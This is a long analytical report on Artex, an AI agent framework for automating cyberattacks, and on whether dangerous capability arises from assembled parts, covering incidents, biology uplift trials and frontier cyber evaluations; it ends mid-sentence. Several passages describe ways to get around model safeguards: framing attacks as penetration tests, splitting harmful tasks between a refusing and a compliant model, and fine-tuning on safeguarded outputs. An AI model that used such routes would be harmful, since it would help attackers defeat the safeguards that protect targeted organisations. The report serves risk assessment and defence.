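The developer, who goes by Autumn-27, put Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub in July, according to an FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August and reports that the account belongs to a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The FBI says malicious use had begun by August.

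Few people were running Artex at that point. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. The rise came soon afterwards. The developer removed Artex from GitHub on 8 October, after security companies had linked it to state-aligned hackers. The developer said Artex was for authorised tests and denied responsibility for crimes others committed with it.

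Most of the official warnings came after the removal. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave companies advice about Artex and similar tools. The FBI's alert followed on 13 November, and on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

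The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued its own alert on 30 November, according to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026). Agentic offensive frameworks are ready-made hacking scaffolds such as Artex. CISA disclosed in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were involved, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

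On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from Artex to the whole class of tools. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes Artex as one example of a shift towards largely automated attacks. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. An executive order directs the agency to use the term, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

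### The parts and who pays for them

An operator types a goal in ordinary language, and Artex divides the work among several specialised agents. These agents run the same loop as a coding agent but use security tools. The NCSC found that the tools are common, off-the-shelf software that attackers already had (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). Artex can run on a closed model such as Claude or GPT, or on one from the DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi families.

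The FBI examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found that they ran mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed the models' popularity to their balance of capability and low cost, and to the lack of visible safeguards when an operator described the job as a penetration test. Attackers therefore did not need to remove refusals from the model. A developer who wants to serve real penetration testers will find this hard to fix, because an attacker can type the same request.

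The FBI could examine only the copies it had access to, and careful groups probably left fewer copies behind. But if its sample is typical, most attackers didn't use the strongest model available, so holding back the strongest models for a few months would have made little difference to them.

An access key is a code that lets a program use a model and bills the owner's account. Attackers who steal keys avoid paying for a model and don't risk having their own account cut off. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes a post that Amazon's threat analysts published on 13 November about attackers who used Artex to steal keys and then ran their own agents on them. According to Greig, Amazon called one operation "self-sustaining" because it used stolen keys to pay for the search for more keys. The provider can cancel a key once someone reports the theft, but by then the attackers may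 have others.

Even attackers who pay for their own models don't need much money. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar campaign that began on 25 September. One hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks and breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek and Claude Code.

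Each attempt therefore cost about $4, and about 8% succeeded, so each breach cost $50. At the same success rate, $500 FPV drones would cost about $6,000 per hit.

In October, attackers used an AI agent to get into accounts at OpenCode, which makes a popular coding scaffold, and spent the users' money. Some people lost as much as $1,700, according to Forlini, though most victims probably lost less. At $50 per breach, $1,700 from one stolen account would pay for 34 breaches.

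### What the attackers achieved

The FBI reported that some intrusions with Artex went from initial targeting to privileged access, meaning administrator-level control such as the power to create accounts or turn off security software, in under three hours. A separate criminal using a framework with several agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). These figures show how fast an attack can go, but they don't show how much time the tools usually save, which would require knowing how long a typical attack takes and how long people would take to carry out the same attack.

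In South Korea, financially motivated attackers used Artex against financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. Attackers also used it against financial institutions in Japan. In another campaign, they targeted cryptocurrency exchanges, using live deepfake video to get past identity checks.

The attack on ConnectWise may have reached many more organisations. ConnectWise sells software for managing other companies' computer systems, so an intruder who gets into one of its services may be able to reach its customers. After the attackers compromised its cloud backup service, there were attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customers, though the number of successful sign-ins could be far smaller.

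Artex was also reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October, according to Martin. The NCSC saw some attacks that caused downtime and others that gave attackers a foothold for later use. None of these accounts includes deaths or physical damage, so they are stronger evidence for the claim about frequency than for the one about severity.

An FBI official said that Artex did not appear to be connected to several disruptions that happened at about the same time as the FBI's November alert, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). These were problems with the National Security Agency's internal network, JPMorgan Chase's banking services and Microsoft Outlook, and a nationwide halt to flights.

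The size of the overall rise is also uncertain. The 5 December notice gives no number of incidents, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) pointed out. Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some security firms were struggling to keep up with a rise in attacks they blamed on AI, but others disagreed.

### Why the console counts differ

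Operators control Artex through a web page called a console. Many leave their consoles exposed to the internet, where researchers can recognise them by their icon. Counts of these exposed consoles differ by a factor of ten.

| Count | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 831 | Addresses where a console appeared between 1 June and the takedown on 8 October |
| 1,465 | Hosts, meaning computers with an exposed console, in early November |
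| Over 1,600 | Exposed consoles in early November, as the FBI reported |
| About 4,200 | Consoles online during the last week of a scan that ended on 24 November |
| 8,427 | All addresses where a console appeared between 1 June and 24 November |

The figure of 1,465 comes from *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), a post for Censys, a company that scans the internet. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) reports that many of these consoles were on rented servers set up from a template, so one deployment could easily account for several hosts. The FBI's figure also came from Censys, and consoles were multiplying so quickly that a few days between scans could explain the difference.

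The largest count, from The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), is cumulative. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less, and about one in six lasted 30 days or more. A console that moved to a new address counted again, so someone who moved their console every week for two months would appear eight or nine times.

None of these numbers counts attacks. Many consoles belong to researchers and red teams, whose job is to attack their own organisation or a client's with permission. Other people may have installed Artex out of curiosity and never used it. Counting consoles can also understate the danger, since one console can attack many organisations at once and a scan can't find consoles behind a firewall. The FBI thinks the number of deployments is much higher than the number exposed. Skilled intruders are probably the most likely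 to hide theirs.

The language of the consoles is also weak evidence about their owners. Of the consoles with a readable title, about 80% were in Chinese and 19% in English, but someone can install a version in a language they don't speak.

### The failed takedown

An English translation of Artex appeared on GitHub on the day the developer removed the original. By 24 November, the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. The original had received between 1,500 and 2,000 in its first ten weeks. Users had also made more than 6,900 forks, or editable copies, of the translation. On 20 November, they made a new fork about every two minutes. A commercial version, Artex Pro, is also available.

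About 90% of the 8,427 console addresses first appeared after the takedown. New ones were appearing at 900 to 1,300 a week, up from fewer than ten a week in August.

The takedown didn't stop Artex from spreading, but it may not have caused the growth. The 831 addresses that appeared before it must have arrived mostly in September and early October, at roughly 150 a week on average, so use was already growing fast. News of the attacks and an English version would probably have brought in many more users even if the original had stayed online.

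Attackers soon began using some of the forks. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* reported in November that they were using one, AntiFox, to look for passwords and keys and get into Amazon cloud accounts. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 versions from 11 forks and found agents that replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes, so a defender's list of known addresses will always be out of date.

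Removing every copy of Artex would leave its competitors in place. CISA and the NCSC between them named seven, including PentAGI and Cairn, which were both online before Artex. Artex is the newest framework in The Hacker News' comparison and by far the most widely deployed, so a newer one could presumably overtake it just as quickly.

### What was new about the attacks

The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. CISA agreed that the frameworks don't change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. But the NCSC found that the agents worked faster than people, were cheap to run at scale, searched exhaustively and learned from failures immediately.

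Speed and low cost can still change who gets attacked. The FBI found Artex especially good at breaking into neglected systems, such as supplier portals, employee apps and old services still running. A human intruder might not bother to check them all. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues predicted that automation would lead attackers to target systems that had not been worth the effort before, and these attacks fit that prediction well.

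Persistence also matters more against many targets than against one. The agents send so many requests that security software can easily notice them. Someone trying to get into one particular bank has to avoid that, but if an alarm ends the attack on one of 1,200 websites, the attacker can still try the other 1,199. At a success rate of 8%, attacking 30 websites gives a better than 90% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent.

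An alarm does not always stop an attack, and the FBI warned that the agents may finish before defenders can organise a response. The NCSC is more optimistic about detection for now, though it expects that future frameworks could emphasise stealth more. The NCSC's sample may also make attacks seem easier to detect than they are, because organisations can report only those they notice.

The NCSC says good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. Most of CISA's advice would have been familiar before Artex. For example, CISA recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing updates promptly and giving each account only the permissions it needs. The FBI's less familiar advice is mainly about speed. The bureau wants organisations to revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected systems automatically, then have staff review what happened.

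Preventable attacks still succeed when organisations don't take precautions against them. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can now find in minutes. Organisations with poor security are most exposed to this change, because they used to have a fair chance that nobody would look.

The agencies differ in how much they emphasize the tools' help to beginners. The FBI reported that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets, while the NCSC compared the tools with what a typical attacker could already do. Both can be right, since a tool that saves an expert time may give a beginner a new ability. However, the published cases don't show that any of the attackers was a beginner. Installing Artex and typing a goal may be easy, but choosing a profitable target and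 selling the stolen data take other skills.

As with most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, people still choose the targets. They also supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup.

### Criminals and states with the same tool

Financially motivated criminals attacked the South Korean institutions, but Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, according to Greig. Amazon linked the theft of access keys to several groups with Chinese connections, though they may not work for the Chinese government.

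A state could easily pay programmers to write its own scaffold, but using Artex saves that work. It may also help to hide who is responsible, because thousands of people have installed Artex, and investigators who find traces of it learn little about which of them used it. Formal programs therefore have good reasons to use the same parts as improvisers, even when they can afford better ones.

Every attack with Artex relied on a scaffold that anyone could download and a model that anyone could rent or copy, which is strong evidence that dangerous capability can be assembled from widely available parts. But the agencies haven't published a breakdown of the incidents by attacker, so the public evidence fits two accounts of who assembled them. If state-backed groups were behind most of the incidents, the autumn's attacks would show formal programs adopting commercial parts. If small criminal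 groups were, the attacks would support the idea that improvisers now cause much of the harm.

Artex is weak evidence for the origin version of the claim. The state-sponsored group that Anthropic described in 2025 had already combined a commercial model with open-source hacking tools, and PentAGI and Cairn were available before Artex. Its developer's main contribution was a convenient package that other people could install, copy and connect to a cheap model.

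## What assembled parts have not delivered

An attack with Artex takes place entirely in software, so the model can carry out every step. A biological attack also requires physical laboratory work, where a chatbot can only advise, and the worst such attack could kill far more people than any drone attack or password theft has. Biology is therefore a hard test of the claim that the worst harms come from assembled systems.

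### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that someone could misuse. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked individually in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

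Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus, though the trial used a harmless one. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out how to do each task and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the usual safety filters. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the statistician assigned the groups.

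The main measure was how many people completed the three tasks at the core of the process. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, overall or on any single task.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. That difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

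So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A very large benefit for these beginners is unlikely, but a useful one is still plausible.

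The models were the best available in mid-2025, but developers have replaced them several times since, so the trial is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a model from December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using its results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to models with better scaffolds or automated laboratory equipment. They also mention newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, that make fewer of the mistakes their participants encountered.

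In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for someone improvising. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked anyone to join the steps into one process.

### Skill that instructions don't carry

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people can't fully put into words. A recipe can tell a baker to knead dough until it feels elastic, but most people learn what that feels like only by kneading. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, for example when judging by eye whether cells are healthy or handling them without contaminating them.

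Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how an experienced person moves. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less sure that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Tacit knowledge explains only part of the result, though. Growing cells is a standard example of a skill that people learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to do it, far more than the researchers expected. The AI group struggled more with a task that depended on choosing the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Beginners may not know enough to notice bad advice, so someone with partial training might gain more from AI than these participants did.

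How long the result will hold depends on whether bad advice or poor manual skill mattered more, because a better model can correct the advice but can do little about the skill. The trial can't cleanly separate the two, because participants chose which tasks to work on and had to finish some before starting others.

Money and scientific training may not be enough either. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, members with scientific degrees and its own laboratories. In the early 1990s it repeatedly attempted biological attacks and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. Its attacks with sarin, a chemical nerve agent, did more harm. They killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands more. The group still killed far fewer people than its leaders intended,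 and the plant it built to make sarin in bulk never worked properly.

Aum ran an organised, funded weapons effort rather than improvising, so its failure in biology suggests that a few people with less money and training would also fail. But it was only one group, and its secrecy and impatient leader may have hurt it as much as any lack of skill. It also had no AI to consult, and a competent adviser might have caught some of its mistakes. The Soviet Union did develop biological weapons, in a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. The dangerous capability in biology came from formal programs, and no improviser is known to have matched it.

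### The weakest link

A bicycle without a chain doesn't go anywhere, however good its wheels are. The same is true of any system in which every part is essential. The chance that the whole system works can't be higher than the chance of obtaining its hardest part:

P(the system works) ≤ the smallest of P(part 1), P(part 2), …, P(part *n*)

If only one group in fifty can supply the hardest part, at most one in fifty will succeed, even if everything else is free.

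In the biology trial, for example, AI helped most with growing cells, which wasn't the hardest part of the work. The AI group's success rate at this task was more than 13 percentage points higher than the other group's, but only about 6% of each group completed the core tasks because the other tasks stopped almost everyone.

Improvised assembly should therefore work best when people can get every essential part and each attempt costs little enough to repeat after a failure. Repeated attempts can make up for parts that work badly, as they do for FPV drones, most of which miss, but not for a missing part.

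| Capability | Can the public get every essential part? | What a failed attempt costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small armed drones | Nearly, though the explosive is harder to get | About $500 and 15 minutes |
| Hacking neglected websites | Yes | About $4 in one campaign |
| Hacking a well-defended company | Only if an available model is good enough | Possibly the whole operation, if defenders notice |
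| Biological weapons | No, because skill is not for sale in the same way | Days or weeks of work, and danger to the builder |

Some failures are also easier to diagnose than others. A drone pilot can often see on video what went wrong, and a hacking agent gets an error message. A beginner whose experiment fails after several days may not know which step to change, so the next attempt may fail for the same reason.

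The cheapest attacks to repeat usually do little harm individually. A small drone carries a small warhead, and one breached website is rarely a disaster. Severe harm then requires many attacks, which in the case of drones took a state budget of billions of dollars. Software is the exception because a single intrusion, like the one at ConnectWise, may expose thousands of customers. Severe harm from a small group therefore seems more plausible in hacking than with drones.

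Formal programs are still behind most severe cyberattacks. NotPetya, one of the costliest, spread in 2017 from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. But its makers also used a technique that had been stolen from the US National Security Agency and published, so by then anyone could copy it.

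The answers in the table can change, as happened when Ukrainian firms developed the jam-resistant radios they couldn't buy. Better models and automated laboratories could supply some of the skill that beginners lacked in 2025.

### Mythos Preview and the question of origin

The strongest hacking models are evidence against the origin version of the claim, that new dangerous capabilities appear first in assembled systems. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, so outsiders couldn't have assembled anything from it beforehand. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute called the model a step up from earlier ones, especially on attacks with many steps. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack.

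Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index. Most of the tests measure exploitation, or turning a weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview reached its score in April, about seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 would have predicted, though the 90% confidence interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released at about the same time, was about three months ahead of the trend.

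Some critics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the disagreement arose because several comparisons had used an early, much weaker version of Mythos Preview, and many of the tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

The evidence is less clear for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. AISLE's tests of cheap models also suggest this. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, whose developers had already searched it with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms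 and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

Security practitioners were also less alarmed than governments. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some doubted a model like Mythos would immediately let criminals do things they couldn't do before. Isaac Evans, the head of Semgrep, called it "a real technical advance" but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about its use in practice. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) emphasised how much the models depended on people to direct them and check their work.

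These doubts are about how much harm would follow, while the origin version is about who had the ability first. A company with a large research budget was first to have the ability for exploitation. Improvisers could download something comparable about seven months later, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Anthropic's own staff used the model to find flaws and build attacks before anyone outside could add a scaffold to it. Supporters of the origin version could reply that Anthropic had no weapons program and that a general-purpose model is itself a part. That is a fair description of the model after release, but it doesn't change when the capability first appeared.

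State agencies may have had similar models even earlier. In 2025 the UK's NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking operations more effective. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, it expected only "highly capable state actors" to have the resources to build their own offensive models, while most other attackers would use ready-made ones. If a state did have such a model in secret, the origin version would be even harder to defend.

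### The hardest simulated network

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how, eight months after Mythos Preview, two OpenAI models became the first to break into the institute's hardest cyber range without human help.

Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, whose designers planted a weak route for the model to find, Zero Energy has no planted route and follows many standard defensive practices, so the models had to find their own way in.

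| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row. It could still fail sometimes, but the chance of that streak would be below 5% if its true success rate were under 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

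The conditions helped the models in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer possible ways in. They had no internet access, which probably made their job harder.

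AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That is reasonable for finding a route through a network, since nobody tried every way of getting more out of the models. It is a less reliable guide to real attacks, where an alert security team could end the attempt, because the test provides no evidence about whether the models could evade such a team.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* did test how well the model could avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as the 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%.

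Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The apparent conflict with AISI's result may arise because the two organisations attacked different systems and because neither "hardened" nor "fully hardened" has an agreed meaning. The definition matters because OpenAI uses the word "hardened" to define Critical, its top level of cyber risk. A model is rated Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal, or build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical.

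The version of GPT-6.2 Astra that solved Zero Energy is not a commercial part. OpenAI sells the model with safeguards and, according to Thesis9, reserves a more permissive version for approved security users, whose activity it monitors. Kimi K3.1 Pro never got into the same network, so someone working from commercial parts still lacks a model that can break into a network this well built.

### Why the cases are hard to count

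States hide their operations better than amateurs do, so a list of known incidents can overstate the amateurs' share. If each group carried out 100 operations and investigators detected 90 of the amateurs' but only 10 of the states', amateurs would account for 90% of the published list despite carrying out only half of the operations.

A state can also keep a capability for years without using it, in which case there is no incident to find. An agent that tries every way into a thousand websites, by contrast, leaves traces on all of them.

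Whether states or lone hackers appear more active can depend on which targets are counted. Hostile states were behind three quarters of cyberattacks on the UK's critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies, over the past year, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* covers the start of 2026. The lone hacker with the $5,000 budget attacked more than 1,200 websites. By number of attempts, one person was six times as active as several governments, but attempts are a poor measure of danger. The infrastructure figures also don't show whether the attackers used purpose-made tools or downloaded ones.

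Official counts are also slow. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November officials pointed to a surge in software flaws being found but said experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September, about two months before the earlier statement.

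Many cases combine the work of a formal program with people or parts from outside one. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, although some scientists dispute this. If the FBI is right, the attacker acted alone, but a formal program had provided the training, equipment and material. In Operation Spiderweb, a state agency planned and carried out the attack using commercial parts.

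Mixed cases can change a tally substantially. If 30 of 100 incidents are clearly improvised, 30 clearly come from formal programs and 40 are mixed, the improvisers' share could be anything from 30% to 70%, depending on how the person counting classifies the mixed ones.

Rare catastrophes pose a different problem because they are usually absent from the record until one happens. An event with a 1% chance each year has about a 90% chance of not occurring in a given decade. If it would kill 100,000 people, it still averages 1,000 deaths a year, more than many of the common kinds of attack on incident lists.

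No non-state group is known to have carried out a mass-casualty biological attack in the 31 years since Aum's attack in Tokyo. That is encouraging, but even if the chance of such an attack were 9% every year, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none. The calculation also assumes constant risk. Would-be attackers had no AI to help them for most of that period, so the record is a poor guide to the risk if models now make the work much easier.

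## Why tests of single models miss assembled capability

Past attacks are a poor guide to rare catastrophes, so AI developers test a model's skill at hacking, biology and other risky subjects before they release it. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have promised stronger protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of the 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine had set capability thresholds, and seven said they would try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation.

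Developers usually test one model in a scaffold they choose. Their policies do allow for outsiders building on the model. Google DeepMind tries to use the kind of scaffold that people are likely to build, Meta considers which tools a particular attacker could get, and Microsoft mentions setups with several agents. But those agents may all be copies of one model, whereas an attacker has no reason to use only one company's products. Attackers can also keep improving an agent after its release, and the harm they do depends on factors that a capability threshold leaves out, such as price.

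### Pairing a skilled model with a willing one

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) divided harmful tasks into parts and gave each part to the better suited of two models, a leading model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one that usually complied. The leading model received only requests that looked harmless, so the researchers didn't have to defeat its safeguards.

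The tasks were of four kinds: writing programs with a deliberate security flaw, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts, and composing tweets to turn people against a politician. Each model also tried the tasks alone. Dividing a task can help even without a second model, so in some of these solo attempts one model did every part of a divided task.

| Task | Models | Best result alone | Together |
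| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs with a security flaw | Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Programs with a security flaw | Claude 3 Opus and Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral 8x7B | 11% | 22% |

The jump from 3% to 43% is the largest for the flawed programs. Adding Claude only doubled Mistral 7B's success rate, because Mistral 7B was already fairly good at writing them. For the tweets, the improvement from pairing grew from 5% to 33% when the same messages had to sway two people instead of one, which suggests that pairing helps more with harder tasks.

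The exact rates are uncertain. An AI model wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 both judged the results and simulated the people reading the tweets. The rates also don't describe current models, since the newest ones in the study came out in early 2024. For hacking, an attacker may no longer need to combine two models, because the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and refused none of the tasks.

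### When a pair beats both of its members

Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied a model's accuracy by its compliance to estimate how dangerous it was. A similar calculation shows when two models can do more together than either can alone.

Suppose a task has a hard part that looks harmless and an easy part that is obviously harmful. Model A completes the hard part with probability *a*₁ and the easy part with probability *a*₂, and model B does so with probabilities *b*₁ and *b*₂. A probability can be low because the model lacks the skill or because it refuses. Alone, the models complete the whole task with probabilities *a*₁*a*₂ and *b*₁*b*₂. If each part goes to the model that does it better, and each model can work from the other's output, the pair succeeds with probability

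max(*a*₁, *b*₁) × max(*a*₂, *b*₂)

The combined result is never lower than either model's own result, and it is higher than both exactly when each model is better at one of the two parts.

| | Hard, harmless part | Easy, harmful part | Whole task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model that refuses | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Weak model that complies | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| The two together | 90% | 80% | 72% |

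If a developer treated any success rate under 5% as safe, both of these hypothetical models would pass, yet together they succeed almost 75% of the time.

If one model in a pair refuses harmful requests, the pair can succeed only if that model supplies the skill and the other is willing to comply. Consistent with this, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet both refused to write flawed programs in the experiment, and pairing them produced no successes. The willing model must also be capable enough to do its part. Opus paired with Llama 2 13B had a success rate of only 4%.

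Pairing stops helping if the hard part also looks harmful. If the strong model completed only 2% of the hard parts because it refused the rest, it would be better to use the weak model, which completes 5%, and the pair's overall success rate would fall back to 4%. Pairing should therefore help most where the difficult work is also ordinary, as it often is in programming.

A person who can do the harmful part by hand needs only the strong model. Jones and colleagues therefore expect a second model to matter mainly when an attack has to run automatically or when the task is beyond any human.

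Models can also pass on skill in a more lasting way, through training. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that open models trained on harmless-looking answers from stronger, safeguarded models gained some of those models' dangerous ability.

### Improvements after release

A developer has to finish its first tests before release, but outsiders can keep improving an agent for as long as they have the model. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much improvement was possible on a small budget.

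Researchers put Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, into an existing hacking scaffold and tested it on 36 puzzles from a contest for high school students. With one attempt at each puzzle, the agent solved 58% on average, or about 21. The researchers then allowed it computing time equivalent to eight hours on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36. The agent had no help from experts or stronger models and could only try more often, try for longer or learn from its own attempts. Its score rose by more than 40%, to the equivalent of at least 29 puzzles.

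Some of that gain came from counting a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts worked, which developers already allow for. According to Wei and colleagues, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30 attempts at each hacking task, and OpenAI counted a success in any of 12 attempts for o3. But none of the seven earlier tests in their comparison had let an agent revise its own instructions, redesign its scaffold or train on its own successes. All three methods improved the results. Training on only 33 successful attempts raised the model's score on puzzles it hadn't seen.

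Each extra attempt adds less than the one before. Gains are also harder to achieve against a defended network, where the attacker can't simply retry and has to improve the agent on practice problems beforehand. That takes more computing power, and the benefit is less certain. Since the puzzles were easy and the model is now old, a 2026 model might gain much more or much less.

Even so, thousands of people could afford to spend $36 on an attempt. By late November 2026, users had made more than 6,900 editable copies of Artex's English translation. If only one in a hundred included a real improvement, there would still be about 70 improved versions, probably far more than a developer's own testers would try.

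Each new model can be combined with every existing one. Twenty models make 190 possible pairs (*n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* models), and the 21st adds 20 more. A developer can't test its model in combination with one that a competitor will release two months later.

### What a model can't see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of a safe model altogether. They made the case in March 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their own newsletter. The argument is mainly about misuse, and it has four steps:

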